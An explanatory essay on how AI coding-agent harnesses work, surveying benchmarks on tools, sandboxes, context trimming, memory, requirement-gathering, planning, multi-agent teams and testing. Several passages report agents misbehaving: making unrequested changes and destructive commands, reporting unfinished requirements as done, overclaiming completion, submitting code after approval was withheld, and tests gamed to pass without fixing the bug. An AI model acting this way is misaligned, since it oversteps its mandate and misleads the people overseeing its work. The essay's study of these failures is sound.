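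Better tools did not stop the agent from writing bad fixes. Yang and colleagues had a model sort 248 of the failed runs by cause. Repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4%, while in 52.0% the agent had written a fix that was wrong or too narrow. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 12.5%. The best earlier system, which chose files by matching words and asked for a fix in one go, had solved 3.8%.

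### A fixed sequence instead of a loop

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether that year's models should choose their own actions. They thought that agents used complicated tools badly, strayed from the task because nothing checked whether an action made sense, and were poor at discarding misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil every later step. An agent might also take 30 or 40 turns, which made it tedious to find the bad one afterwards.

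Their alternative, Agentless, takes every bug through the same three stages. In the first stage, it locates the bug. It shows the model a tree of the project's file names and asks which files look suspicious. It then shows only the headings of the classes and functions in the top three files and asks which ones matter. Finally, it shows the code of those parts and asks for the exact places to edit, repeating this step to get four sets of places.

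To repair the bug, Agentless has the model write ten candidate fixes for each set, 40 in total. In the validation stage, the model also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug, and Agentless keeps the most common test that reproduces it on the original code. It throws out candidates that break more existing tests than the others, prefers those that pass the new test, and picks the most frequent fix among those that remain.

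Agentless never lets the model choose what to do next, yet it solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53. Several closed commercial products scored higher than Agentless, up to 43%, but no open-source agent did. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

Some of that advantage comes from trying 40 times and voting, which an agent could do too. Many of the tests Agentless used for validation were also unreliable. It produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests showed the bug as fixed when the researchers applied the developers' real fixes.

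A fixed sequence also can't adapt to an unexpected result. For the invented calendar bug, Agentless would probably find the month calendar, but its tests would run on a machine set to UTC, where the bug doesn't appear. Unless one of its sampled tests set another time zone, it would fall back on the existing tests, which pass despite the bug, and on a vote among 40 candidate fixes. An agent in a loop could at least investigate why it can't reproduce the problem. By 2026, all eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined let the model choose its actions.

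### Back to the shell

Much of SWE-agent's special interface has since become optional. Mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, the Linux shell, and SWE-bench now uses it to compare models on equal terms. Other harnesses typically add a tool for editing. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Anthropic's models edit better with a command that replaces one piece of text with another, and OpenAI's with one that applies a patch, a compact list of changed lines. In results that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected, mini-SWE-agent scored 11 points below the best harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4 below with the Claude Opus 4 generation.

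Whether a shell is enough still depends on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell, with two harnesses that add tools for reading, searching and editing, on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved almost the same number of tasks in all three. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the fuller harnesses than in the other two harnesses. The choice of harness made more difference to the number of tokens Kimi K3 used per solved task, which was 2.6 million with only a shell and 1.3 million in one of the fuller harnesses. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

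Fan and colleagues found bigger effects on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Removing the special tools raised the success rate of their largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, from 65.8% to 69.4% and halved its cost, because it could combine several operations in one shell command. The same change lowered the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B from 25.2% to 10.2% and that of Mistral Medium 3.5 from 68.6% to 45.4%, although Mistral had been the strongest of the four models with the full set of tools. A third of Mistral's shell-only runs ended before it had edited anything. But on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, Mistral did slightly better with only the shell.

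Mistral's result suggests that a model's need for tools doesn't depend only on how strong the model is. A model probably does best with tools like those it practised on. Still, Cognition has removed components as models improved. In Latent Space's 2026 podcast *The Age of Async Agents*, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan recalled that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, much of the work on Devin was removing parts it no longer needed.

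Some of SWE-agent's ideas survive in newer harnesses. Fan's harness still checks Python files for errors after every edit, and it blocks edits to files the agent hasn't read. It also detects when another program has changed a file since the agent read it.

### Making somebody else's project run

Even with a better model, an agent needs a machine on which the project runs. Suppose the sports-club application needs a particular version of its programming language, 80 libraries, a database with sample clubs, a stand-in for the email service and a password for the login system. If any of these is missing, the agent can still edit the calendar code, but it can't open the calendar to see whether the edit worked.

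Cognition calls this job repo setup, and Yan described it as "a perennial problem since the start of the company". Big repositories keep changing, so a machine that worked last week may lack a library today. Cole Murray, a consultant who built the open-source agent system OpenInspect, said on the same podcast that many of his clients have no proper set-up even for their human developers. They tell new staff, "Go talk to Bob and get the secrets", meaning the passwords and access keys that let programs log in to other systems, but an agent can't go and ask a colleague for them.

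The usual remedy is to set up the machine once and save the result. OpenInspect lets a team write a script that installs everything, then stores a snapshot, a copy of the prepared machine that starts almost instantly. Devin was already starting from snapshots in mid-2024, when Wu explained that for work on Cognition's own code it received a machine ready to run the server and the website. Even a two-file fix needs a machine that can run the project's checks, and Wu (2025), in *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, credits these prepared environments with extending Devin's work from repetitive migrations to ordinary small bugs.

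Teams then have to choose what kind of isolated machine to use. A container, the cheaper option, packages a program with its files and libraries but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that sharing a kernel is too risky because agents write and run unpredictable code, and an agent that broke out of its container could reach the files and passwords of every other session on the machine. Each Devin session therefore runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly.

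Yan also gave a more practical reason. Many real applications use containers, and running containers inside a container gets very awkward. With a full machine, the agent can also open a browser and use desktop programs. Some projects need a particular kind of machine, such as Windows for certain business software. Others need an Android emulator, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Cognition's Android support was still in beta at the time of the podcast, partly because of performance problems.

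After opening a pull request, an agent may also have to wait minutes for automatic checks and days for a reviewer. Keeping its machine on is expensive, but turning it off loses any running programs. Cognition first used ordinary cloud machines, and Yan said that Devin would be "out cold for like 10 minutes" while one shut down or started again. *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (Cognition, 2026) describes the eventual solution, which uses microVMs, a lightweight kind of virtual machine. The system saves a snapshot of the machine's memory, running processes and files, shuts the machine down, and later resumes it exactly where it stopped. The microVMs took more than a year of engineering, and making the snapshots dependable across thousands of simultaneous sessions took longer than any other part of the infrastructure.

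Cognition published both posts to persuade companies to buy Devin instead of building their own agents, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. In the first post, on 20 April, it said there is no way to save a container's full state and restore it later. In the second, three days later, it said only that there is no reliable way. Many programmers manage without any of this. Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in sandbox in Aider, Pi or OpenCode. These tools run on the user's own computer, where the project usually works already and a person is often watching.

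### Keeping the model away from the machine

Murray's OpenInspect runs the loop inside the sandbox, which is simpler because everything about a session is in one place. But any key the harness needs is then in the sandbox too, where the agent could leak it by accident. Murray thinks running the loop outside the sandbox is better and expects to switch to that eventually.

Cognition has kept Devin's "Brain" off the machine from the start, and Yan explained that this makes permissions much easier to manage. People in a company may have access to different repositories even when their agents share one GitHub connection. If the connection's master key were on the machine, anyone who controlled the machine could use that key. Cognition tells customers to put only narrowly limited keys there, and to assume that the user and the agent can do anything those keys allow.

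The separation also lets customers supply their own machines, as Yip describes in *Use E2B as the Execution Layer For Devin Outposts* (2026). But it adds complexity, because the harness has to track a session whose two halves can fail separately.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but not external tools the user connects, which have to enforce their own limits. An agent with a perfectly isolated shell can still damage the company's real database through one of those tools.

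### Finding the relevant code

Once the project runs, the agent has to find the few lines that matter among perhaps hundreds of thousands. The simplest method is text search. The agent guesses a word, such as "calendar", gets a list of the lines that contain it, opens a promising file and guesses again.

Alternatively, the system can build an index in advance using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system cuts the code into chunks, computes an embedding for each, and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the bug report's. In principle, this finds code about dates even if the report never uses the word "date".

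Simple methods for finding code have done well in practice. In a 2024 comparison by Xia and colleagues, a model that looked only at file names picked a set of files containing the right ones for 78.7% of tasks. Embeddings did so for 67.7%, or 70.3% if the model first ruled out irrelevant folders. None of the eleven harnesses in the 2026 source-code study uses embeddings to search code. They rely on fast text search, file-name patterns and parsers that pick out functions and classes. Text search always works on the current version of the code, while an index goes out of date as the agent edits. It also doesn't need to find everything on the first try, because the agent can search again.

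Text search does badly when related pieces of code don't share wording. In the calendar example, the code for reminder emails may use the same date conversion without containing the word "calendar". To find it, the agent has to look up what else calls the conversion function. Wu's 2025 talk lists several sources for such connections, including language servers and the project's history. Language servers are programs that track where a project defines and uses each name, and the history shows which files people tend to change together.

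Cognition also prepares a description of each codebase in advance. It built this for Devin and later released it publicly as DeepWiki, which answers questions about a repository. Aider gives the model a ranked map of the project. Such a map helps an agent that has nothing specific to search for yet, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

Some agents spend much of their time reading and searching. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its running time this way, and every file it opened went into the history.

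### Why the history gets expensive

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness has to send the instructions, every earlier action and every earlier output again each time it wants the next action. If each step adds c tokens, then after n steps the model has processed, in all,

c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of history. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one ends with a history of 200,000 tokens. But along the way the model has processed about 10 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

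Caching removes most of the repeated work. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the model's provider can reuse the calculations for that part and process only what is new. Bolin writes that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving on input tokens at up to 90%. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100-step run costs as much as about 1.2 million ordinary tokens instead of 10 million. But the discounted part of the bill still grows with the square of the number of steps.

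The match has to be exact, which makes caching fragile. Changing the list of tools mid-session forces the model to process everything again. Codex once had a bug that listed some tools in a different order from one request to the next, which was enough to cause cache misses. When the user changes a setting mid-session, Codex therefore adds a new message at the end and leaves the outdated one unchanged.

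Caching does not enlarge the context window. GPT-4 Turbo, which SWE-agent used in 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens, which the example run would have filled after 64 steps. Newer models often have larger windows, but agents also run for longer, so the harness eventually has to discard some of the context.

### What trimming and summarising lose

A harness commonly shortens a history in one of two ways. It can replace the bulky output of old commands with a short note, or ask the model to summarise the early part of the session and continue from the summary. Fan and colleagues tested these methods separately and together, with four context window sizes. In the combined version, the harness starts deleting old outputs when the history reaches 60% of the usable window and starts summarising at 85%. It always keeps the original task and the most recent steps unchanged.

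These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified for the two strongest models, with no trimming and with the combined method:

| Window (tokens) | Nemotron 550B, untrimmed | Nemotron 550B, trimmed | Mistral, untrimmed | Mistral, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 55.6% | 12.6% | 63.8% |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.4% | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

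The untrimmed runs failed mostly because they overflowed the context window. Averaged over the four models, 78.7% of untrimmed runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no trimmed runs overflowed. Most untrimmed runs in the smallest window ended while the agent was still looking for the bug.

The trimmed columns show roughly how much forgetting lowers scores. With a window a quarter of the size, an agent has to discard far more of its history, but Mistral lost only 5 points and Nemotron 550B lost 10. The two smaller models lost 4 points or less. For bugs of this size, most old output evidently isn't worth keeping. Fan and colleagues also tried saving the deleted outputs and giving the model a tool to retrieve them. In more than half of the settings with this tool, no model used it, and it didn't improve the results. An agent that needs an old file can usually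 open it again.

These figures measure the damage from running out of space, but they don't show whether a model gets worse as its window fills up. There is some evidence that it does, since SWE-agent did better when it kept only the last five outputs, and length alone reduced accuracy in Sinha's dictionary task. But SWE-agent's result comes from a 2024 model and the dictionary task involved no coding, so the size of this effect in current coding agents is still rather uncertain.

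A summary can also lose a detail that matters. Suppose the agent checks the calendar, finds nothing wrong and moves on, and 40 steps later the harness summarises the session. The summary "Month view shows all-day events on the correct date" would be accurate, but it omits that the machine's clock was set to UTC, because nobody yet knew this was important. The agent now has a false conclusion in its history and no evidence against it. It could open the calendar again, but it has no obvious reason to.

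Codex used to summarise the conversation history only when the user typed a command, and the summary was ordinary text. It now does so automatically when the history passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, Bolin writes, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. This item may well keep more than a written summary would, but users can't read it to find out why the agent has forgotten something.

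### Memory from one task to the next

When a session ends, even the summary is usually lost. A human developer who worked on the time-zone bug on Monday would remember it on Friday, but an agent has to start again from the project's files. Most of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied make up for this with plain text files in the repository. The team uses these files to explain how the project works, and the harness adds them to the prompt.

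In Yan's experience, people rarely write such notes. Devin's Knowledge system suggests them. When a user corrects Devin, it offers to remember the correction, and the user accepts or rejects. Yan thought about 95% of Devin's memories came from these suggestions. The hard part is deciding how general a memory should be. If someone once asks for a pull request as a draft, Devin shouldn't open everybody's pull requests as drafts from then on, though it might be right to remember that this one person likes drafts. With thousands of memories, Devin also has to retrieve the few relevant ones at the right moment without filling the context window with the rest.

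Cognition promised in its March 2024 launch post that Devin could learn over time. It has since rebuilt Devin's memory system several times, and in 2026 Yan was still unsure whether the current version would last. One idea was to store memories as ordinary files and let Devin search them as it searches code, because models have become very good at that kind of search. Murray had so far left memory out of OpenInspect because he considered it an unsolved problem.

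## Working out what is wanted and planning the work

Remembering that one user likes draft pull requests fills a small gap in an agent's knowledge, but most requests leave much bigger gaps. Scott Wu complained that users under-specify tasks. People normally talk to colleagues this way, and colleagues can fill in the rest. A specification states what the finished software must do in enough detail for someone to check every point. An agent usually receives only a request, and often nobody has written a specification.

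### What a request leaves out

The club secretary's issue about the month calendar is two sentences long. It doesn't mention the project's conventions, because the secretary doesn't know them. The maintainers may want all date handling in one module, or a new test with every bug fix. Regular contributors do these things without thinking, but an agent can't reliably work out such habits from a bug report. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers work with an agent on open-source projects, and one developer told the agent about a convention of this kind: "Usually we don't set an upperbound. I think 3.10 should be fine now".

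People may also want different things. The secretary wants the tournament on the right day by Saturday, while the maintainer may not want anyone to change date handling before the next release. A careful agent would have to discover this conflict and find out who gets to decide.

Some facts exist only in a colleague's head. Perhaps whoever wrote the reminder emails knows that one large club, which exports its fixtures to another program, has already corrected for the wrong dates. Fixing the calendar would then break the export, and no search of the repository would reveal this. In one session that Kumar and colleagues observed, the agent started a test run that seemed to be taking too long. The developer knew the project well enough to conclude from the delay alone that the tests were failing, while the agent had to wait for the result.

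A stronger model is better at guessing common conventions because it has learned from many projects, but it still can't guess what one club does with its exports.

### Asking, assuming and investigating

When a request leaves a gap, an agent can ask somebody, assume the most likely answer, or look for evidence in the code, the project's history and its documents. Asking takes up a person's attention, and the answer may take days to arrive. An agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. An assumption causes no trouble unless it turns out to be wrong. Investigation uses tokens and machine time, which are cheap, but it only works if someone has written the answer down.

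Suppose p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, C is the cost of the resulting mistake, and a is the cost of asking. Asking is then worthwhile when

p × C > a

If the agent is 90% sure of an assumption and a mistake would take three hours to redo, acting on the assumption loses 18 minutes on average, so a five-minute question is worth asking. If the mistake would take ten minutes to correct, the average loss is one minute, and the agent should proceed without asking. The harm from a mistake depends heavily on how soon someone notices it. A button in the wrong colour is quick to fix, but a wrong date in Berlin could make a team miss its tournament.

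The formula helps only if the agent notices the gap. For example, an agent that has just seen the correct date on a machine set to UTC has no reason to ask where the secretary lives.

The agent in the study by Kumar and colleagues tended to act without asking. It changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't requested any changes. One developer was pleased that it had anticipated what they wanted, while another had to reject the change and tell it to do only what the prompt said. Unrequested commands did more harm because they were harder to undo. One developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests and deleted the log, and another gave up on an issue after a long series of commands had corrupted the environment.

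The agent ended 62% of its responses by offering a next step, but the developers accepted only 7% of these offers. Most of the offers were too vague to be useful, and many suggested moving on when the code still needed correcting.

### Nineteen developers and their agent

The 19 developers and the researchers all worked at Microsoft. The developers used the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in early 2025. Each worked for about an hour on open issues in a repository they had contributed to before. They attempted 33 issues and dropped four for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as doubting that the issue was valid. They ended up satisfied with the fixes for 16 of the other 29, or 55%.

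How developers handed over the work seemed to matter a lot. Some gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution, and they succeeded 38% of the time. Others divided the issue into smaller tasks and got each one right before starting the next, and they succeeded 83% of the time. The second approach took more effort. These developers wrote an average of 11 prompts per issue instead of 7, and more often read the existing code themselves.

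Developers were also more successful when they told the agent something they knew about the project. They succeeded on 14 of 22 issues, against 2 of 7 for those who passed on only the issue and the error messages. Developers provided such knowledge more often when correcting the agent's work (65% of prompts) than when first asking for a change (49%). People often don't know what an agent needs to be told until they see it make a mistake.

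The sample is small, and the developers were not randomly assigned to a method. Those who split up the work may have understood their issues better. But one developer reported handing over an issue whole when it was very contained and giving more direction when it involved several parts of the codebase. If others chose the same way, the split issues were harder and the comparison understates the benefit of splitting. The 38% figure is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, but the request would still lack the developers' knowledge of their own projects.

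In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much correction newer agents need. They turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents into repeatable tasks. A language model plays the user. It is given what the original user wanted and when that person stepped in, and after each of the agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work and needed fewer corrections. However, the selection favoured tidy work, because the researchers rejected sessions that depended mainly on private passwords, live services or managing pull requests, which are among the things a newcomer to a project most needs help with.

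### A simulated software company

Most coding benchmarks supply the specification and test only whether the agent can implement it. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists several recent exceptions, including Ambig-SWE, which withholds details from the task and provides a simulated user the agent can question. *TOM-SWE* (2025) adds users with different habits and preferences, based on 453 real sessions, and gives the agent access to its earlier sessions with the same user. In these tests one person has the answers, whereas an agent working in a company first has to find out whom to ask.

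*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test of this harder problem, with 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories. Each takes place in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only some of the facts. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives more details. The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can read a project board, documents, chats and old change requests, but the requirements are scattered among six colleagues on average. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

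Of the eleven models tested, the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the target tests, the hidden tests that fail before the change and should pass after it. But an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments, Opus 5.5 completed 7, and no other model completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues an average of less than one message per assignment and obtained only about 2% of the information they had.

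On average, 93% of Opus 5.5's first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for it. It still obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it failed to follow up. Cornelißen reports that colleagues put off answering 450 times, and in 153 of those cases Opus 5.5 never asked again. An agent could easily keep a list of unanswered questions.

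Xuan reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the complete requirements at the start. Each model's pass rate on the target tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed any more assignments.

Part of the explanation is the same arithmetic that makes long tasks hard. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and the agent has an independent 79% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 less than 1% of the time, and it would need about a 97% chance on each to complete half of its assignments. A rise from 63% to 79% is therefore a real improvement, but it would barely change an all-or-nothing score. GPT-6 Astra completed about 8% of its assignments, far more than this calculation predicts, so the missed requirements are probably concentrated in the harder assignments. The experiment could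 also have missed a small gain because there were only eight successes to begin with.

Agents also fail to build things they know about. Of Opus 5.5's failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew but did not implement correctly. In 49 runs it stopped before finishing the assignment, and it sometimes reported unfinished requirements as done. Asking better questions would help, but an agent also has to keep track of dozens of answers for eight hours and act on all of them.

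The simulated colleagues are a weak point of the benchmark, because one language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them, and the researchers didn't check whether real colleagues would answer the same way. Seshadri et al., in a 2026 paper that *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites, concluded that users simulated by language models are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. Real colleagues misremember things and get annoyed by repeated questions. They also sometimes volunteer a fact that nobody thought to ask about, which could make the real job easier. So the 64% might be quite different in a real company. The completion figure is more robust, because it stayed the same when the agent didn't have to ask anyone anything.

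It may not stay that low for long, since newer models do much better on simulated office work. In *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 50% of its runs at the highest effort setting and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68%. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues, in which an agent must meet all its responsibilities and do nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of them, though 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Neither benchmark requires 3,000 lines of code, so these scores are better evidence of how well agents deal with colleagues than of how well they finish the software.

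### From a request to a plan

Once an agent has a reasonable idea of what people want, it has to decide what to do in what order. For the calendar bug, a sensible plan might look like this:

1. Reproduce the bug with an all-day event.
2. Find the code that works out the date in the month calendar.
3. Change that code for all-day events only.
4. Add tests for Chicago and Berlin.
5. Check whether the reminder emails use the same code.
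6. Run all the tests and open a pull request.

The order matters because some steps depend on others. The agent can't safely choose a fix before it has found the cause, and it may have to change the fix it made in step 3 after it learns about the emails in step 5. A better planner would probably check the emails earlier.

A model can plan by reasoning before it acts, but many harnesses also have it write the plan down. Codex and Claude Code give the model a tool for keeping a task list, in which it marks each item as waiting, in progress or done. The model can use the list to see what work remains after hundreds of commands, even if the harness has trimmed the older history. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent can read the project but can't edit it until the user approves the plan. Misunderstandings are easy to correct at this stage. A maintainer who sees "add one day to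 the displayed date" in a plan can object in a few seconds, before there is any code to review.

An agent that writes a good plan may still fail to carry it out. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* asks for a plan to rewrite existing software, then assesses the design, the working result and the evidence that it works. The models needed different follow-up instructions to get from the plan to working software. Claude Fable 5 was told to continue past the plan, build the rewrite and check it against the tests. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Claude Opus 4.7 had written, and the testers twice had to challenge GPT-5.5's claims about what it had finished. The benchmark shows that a person was still directing the work after the planning was over, though the varying instructions make it hard to compare the models.

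More thinking time helps some models much more than others. In *CoworkerBench*, raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort increased its success rate from 20% to 47% and the cost of a run from $0.33 to $2.55. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved clearly. For the other seven models tested at two settings, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

An agent also has to revise its plan as it works. Step 1 of the calendar plan fails because the sandbox shows the correct date. An agent that follows the list mechanically might mark the step as done, or skip it and start editing. A better response is to add a step to find out why the secretary saw something different, since the failure is the most useful information the agent has received so far.

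A wrong decision does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the agent wrongly decides in step 2 that the database stores the wrong date, it may write a script to alter the dates of thousands of stored events, change the code that saves new events, and add tests that expect the altered dates. These changes would all be wrong, but they would be consistent with each other.

Some evidence suggests that agents are slow to abandon such conclusions. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents that take over an existing project and must adapt it to changed requirements. Agents given a correct account of the requirements as they stood before the latest request delivered the complete change only 4.5% of the time. The paper also tests agents given the correct new requirements, and suggests that even then they may keep earlier assumptions or make only local edits, leaving parts of the program that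 still follow the old requirements. This is a hypothesis, but it fits earlier work by Laban and colleagues, who found that models in long conversations can rely too much on their previous answers.

Users can also change the code while the agent is working. The agent then has to notice the change, resolve any conflict with its own work and test the affected parts again. According to *SWE-Touch*, a benchmark for this situation, current models largely lack these abilities.

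When an agent starts badly, the simplest fix is often to go back to the last good version and try again with a better explanation. But the developers in the Microsoft study returned to an earlier point in the conversation in only 15% of issues, and usually asked the agent to repair what it had written. One thought this could waste time on the wrong path, and another complained that the agent responded to bad code by "doubling down by adding more code".

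### One agent or several

In theory, six agents could each take one step of a six-step plan. In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published seemingly opposite advice on dividing work among agents, within a day or so of each other.

Walden Yan set out Cognition's case in a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He argued that every action contains decisions that nobody writes down, so if two agents can't see each other's full history, their decisions will sooner or later conflict. In his example, a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one agent builds a background in the style of Super Mario while another makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each has followed its instructions, and a third agent has to combine the results. Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with the history summarized when it gets too long.

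The calendar bug shows how this could happen in ordinary code. One agent changes the server to send all-day dates without a time. Another, working on the month calendar, adds a day to every all-day event. Either change alone fixes the display in Chicago, but together they make the 14 June tournament appear on the 15th.

Anthropic's post described its research system, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and sends several other agents to search for different things at the same time. Each has its own context window and returns only its findings, so together they can read far more than one agent could. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, the system did about 90% better than a single Claude Opus 4. It also used around 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so it only made sense for valuable questions. Some of the advantage probably came from the extra tokens, since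 Anthropic found that token use alone explained most of the variation in performance on a difficult web-search benchmark.

The two companies disagreed less than their posts suggest. Anthropic said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Ten agents can read ten parts of a repository without interfering with each other, but they run into Yan's problem when they start to write, because one agent's edit changes the facts another is relying on.

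By 2026, both companies' products could split coding work among several agents. Claude Code can send separate agents to investigate a question or run a team of them on one project, and a coordinating Devin can pass parts of a large job to other Devins, each with its own machine. At Anthropic, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote the C compiler that Cotra used as an example. Nicholas Carlini, who ran that project, reported that it went well while there were many separate failing tests to share out. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, one enormous task, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He got them working in parallel again by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that different agents could look for faults in different files.

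That solution required a trusted compiler to compare against, and most projects have nothing like it. CooperBench, which gives agents separate coding tasks that may conflict, found that agents working together perform much worse than a single agent given the same total amount of work. Coordination is therefore worthwhile only if it saves a good deal of time or brings in information that one agent couldn't have.

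Sometimes using several agents is unavoidable because each person involved has their own agent and private information. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into 250 such team tasks. Four or five agents represent different people, such as the programmer, a reviewer, the code owner and the testing lead. Only the programmer's agent can edit the code, and only the testing lead's agent can submit it. The benchmark records separately whether the change fixes the issue and whether the team followed the required process.

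| Model used by the whole team | Issue fixed | Process completed | Issue fixed, leaving out patches with the stray comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 18% |

The last column roughly corrects for a flaw in the benchmark. The agents worked on shortened copies of the files, which began with a two-line comment that the real files don't contain. If an agent's patch included lines from that comment, it couldn't be applied to the real project, so it counted as a failure however good the fix was. This happened in 112 of the 250 Opus 5.5 runs and 47 of the GPT-6.1 Sol runs, which accounts for much of the apparent gap in teamwork between the two. Wang and colleagues also didn't test one agent working alone on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much dividing the work hurt the results.

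Another fault in the set-up affected 150 of the tasks. In these, an agent responsible for quality, security or releases had to approve the change, but the system failed to provide some of the records it needed. With Opus 5.5, this agent withheld approval 120 times, and in 114 of those runs the team waited until it ran out of turns. Twenty of the runs that ran out of turns already contained a correct fix. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the approving agent withheld approval 52 times, and in 49 of those cases the tester's agent submitted the change anyway. Neither model's teams could tell a human that the records were missing, because the benchmark did not include one.

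Teams that completed the process usually still submitted a change that failed. Even with GPT-6.1 Sol, only 36.7% of the changes that passed review, approval and testing fixed the issue. The stray comment accounts for some of these failures. The agents' testing tool also only recorded that a run had taken place and never executed the project's real tests, so every agent in the team could approve a broken change in good faith.

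## Checking the work and recovering from mistakes

Unlike the teams in SWE-Team-Bench, an agent with a working check can catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix. Over a long task, catching most errors helps as much as rarely making them. Checking is therefore the main way to turn an agent that sometimes succeeds into a reliable one. But the agent often has to design the check itself, and it may get the check wrong for the same reason it got the code wrong.

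### The test-and-revise cycle

An agent fixing a bug ideally works like this:

1. Reproduce the bug.
2. Find or write a test that fails because of it.
3. Change the code.
4. Run the new test and the old ones.
5. Read any failure and work out whether the fix, the test or the diagnosis is wrong.
6. Revise, and go back to step 4.

In the invented calendar example, an agent that adds a day to every date passes the Chicago test but fails the Berlin test, so no fixed correction will work. If it then stops converting dates, a test for evening matches fails. The agent learns something from each failure that it probably wouldn't have learned by rereading its code.

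Step 5 is the hard one. Wu said in his 2025 talk that an agent that returns whole pull requests has to know what to test and what to look for, and that giving it a machine that can run commands doesn't supply this knowledge.

Even successful runs often contain errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by 21 combinations of model and harness. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble, such as error messages, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed runs while recovery was still possible. Harder tasks may also produce errors that are harder to act on, so the agent's response may not fully explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. The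 results are also limited to models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Where the cycle breaks down

Often no test for the bug exists, so the agent has to write one. The usual safeguard is to keep the test only if it fails on the original code. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a test may still fail for a reason other than the reported bug. For example, if a calendar shows a tournament on the wrong day, the agent's test might fail because the sandbox's database has no sample club. The agent could then make the test pass by adding a club, without correcting the date.

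*REAgent* (2026) measured how often model-written tests are correct, meaning that they reproduce the bug on the old code and pass once the developers' real fix is in place. When a model wrote tests without further guidance, 13% were correct. REAgent's more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%, and more of its tests were correct when it ran more iterations. Even tests this unreliable improved the final fixes, perhaps because a test with the wrong expected answer can still expose a crash.

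A test can also check the wrong thing, because an agent that has misread an issue will probably base its test on the same misreading. Its incorrect fix will then pass. This may be one reason why writing more tests seems to help so little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and created new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them on 97.6%.

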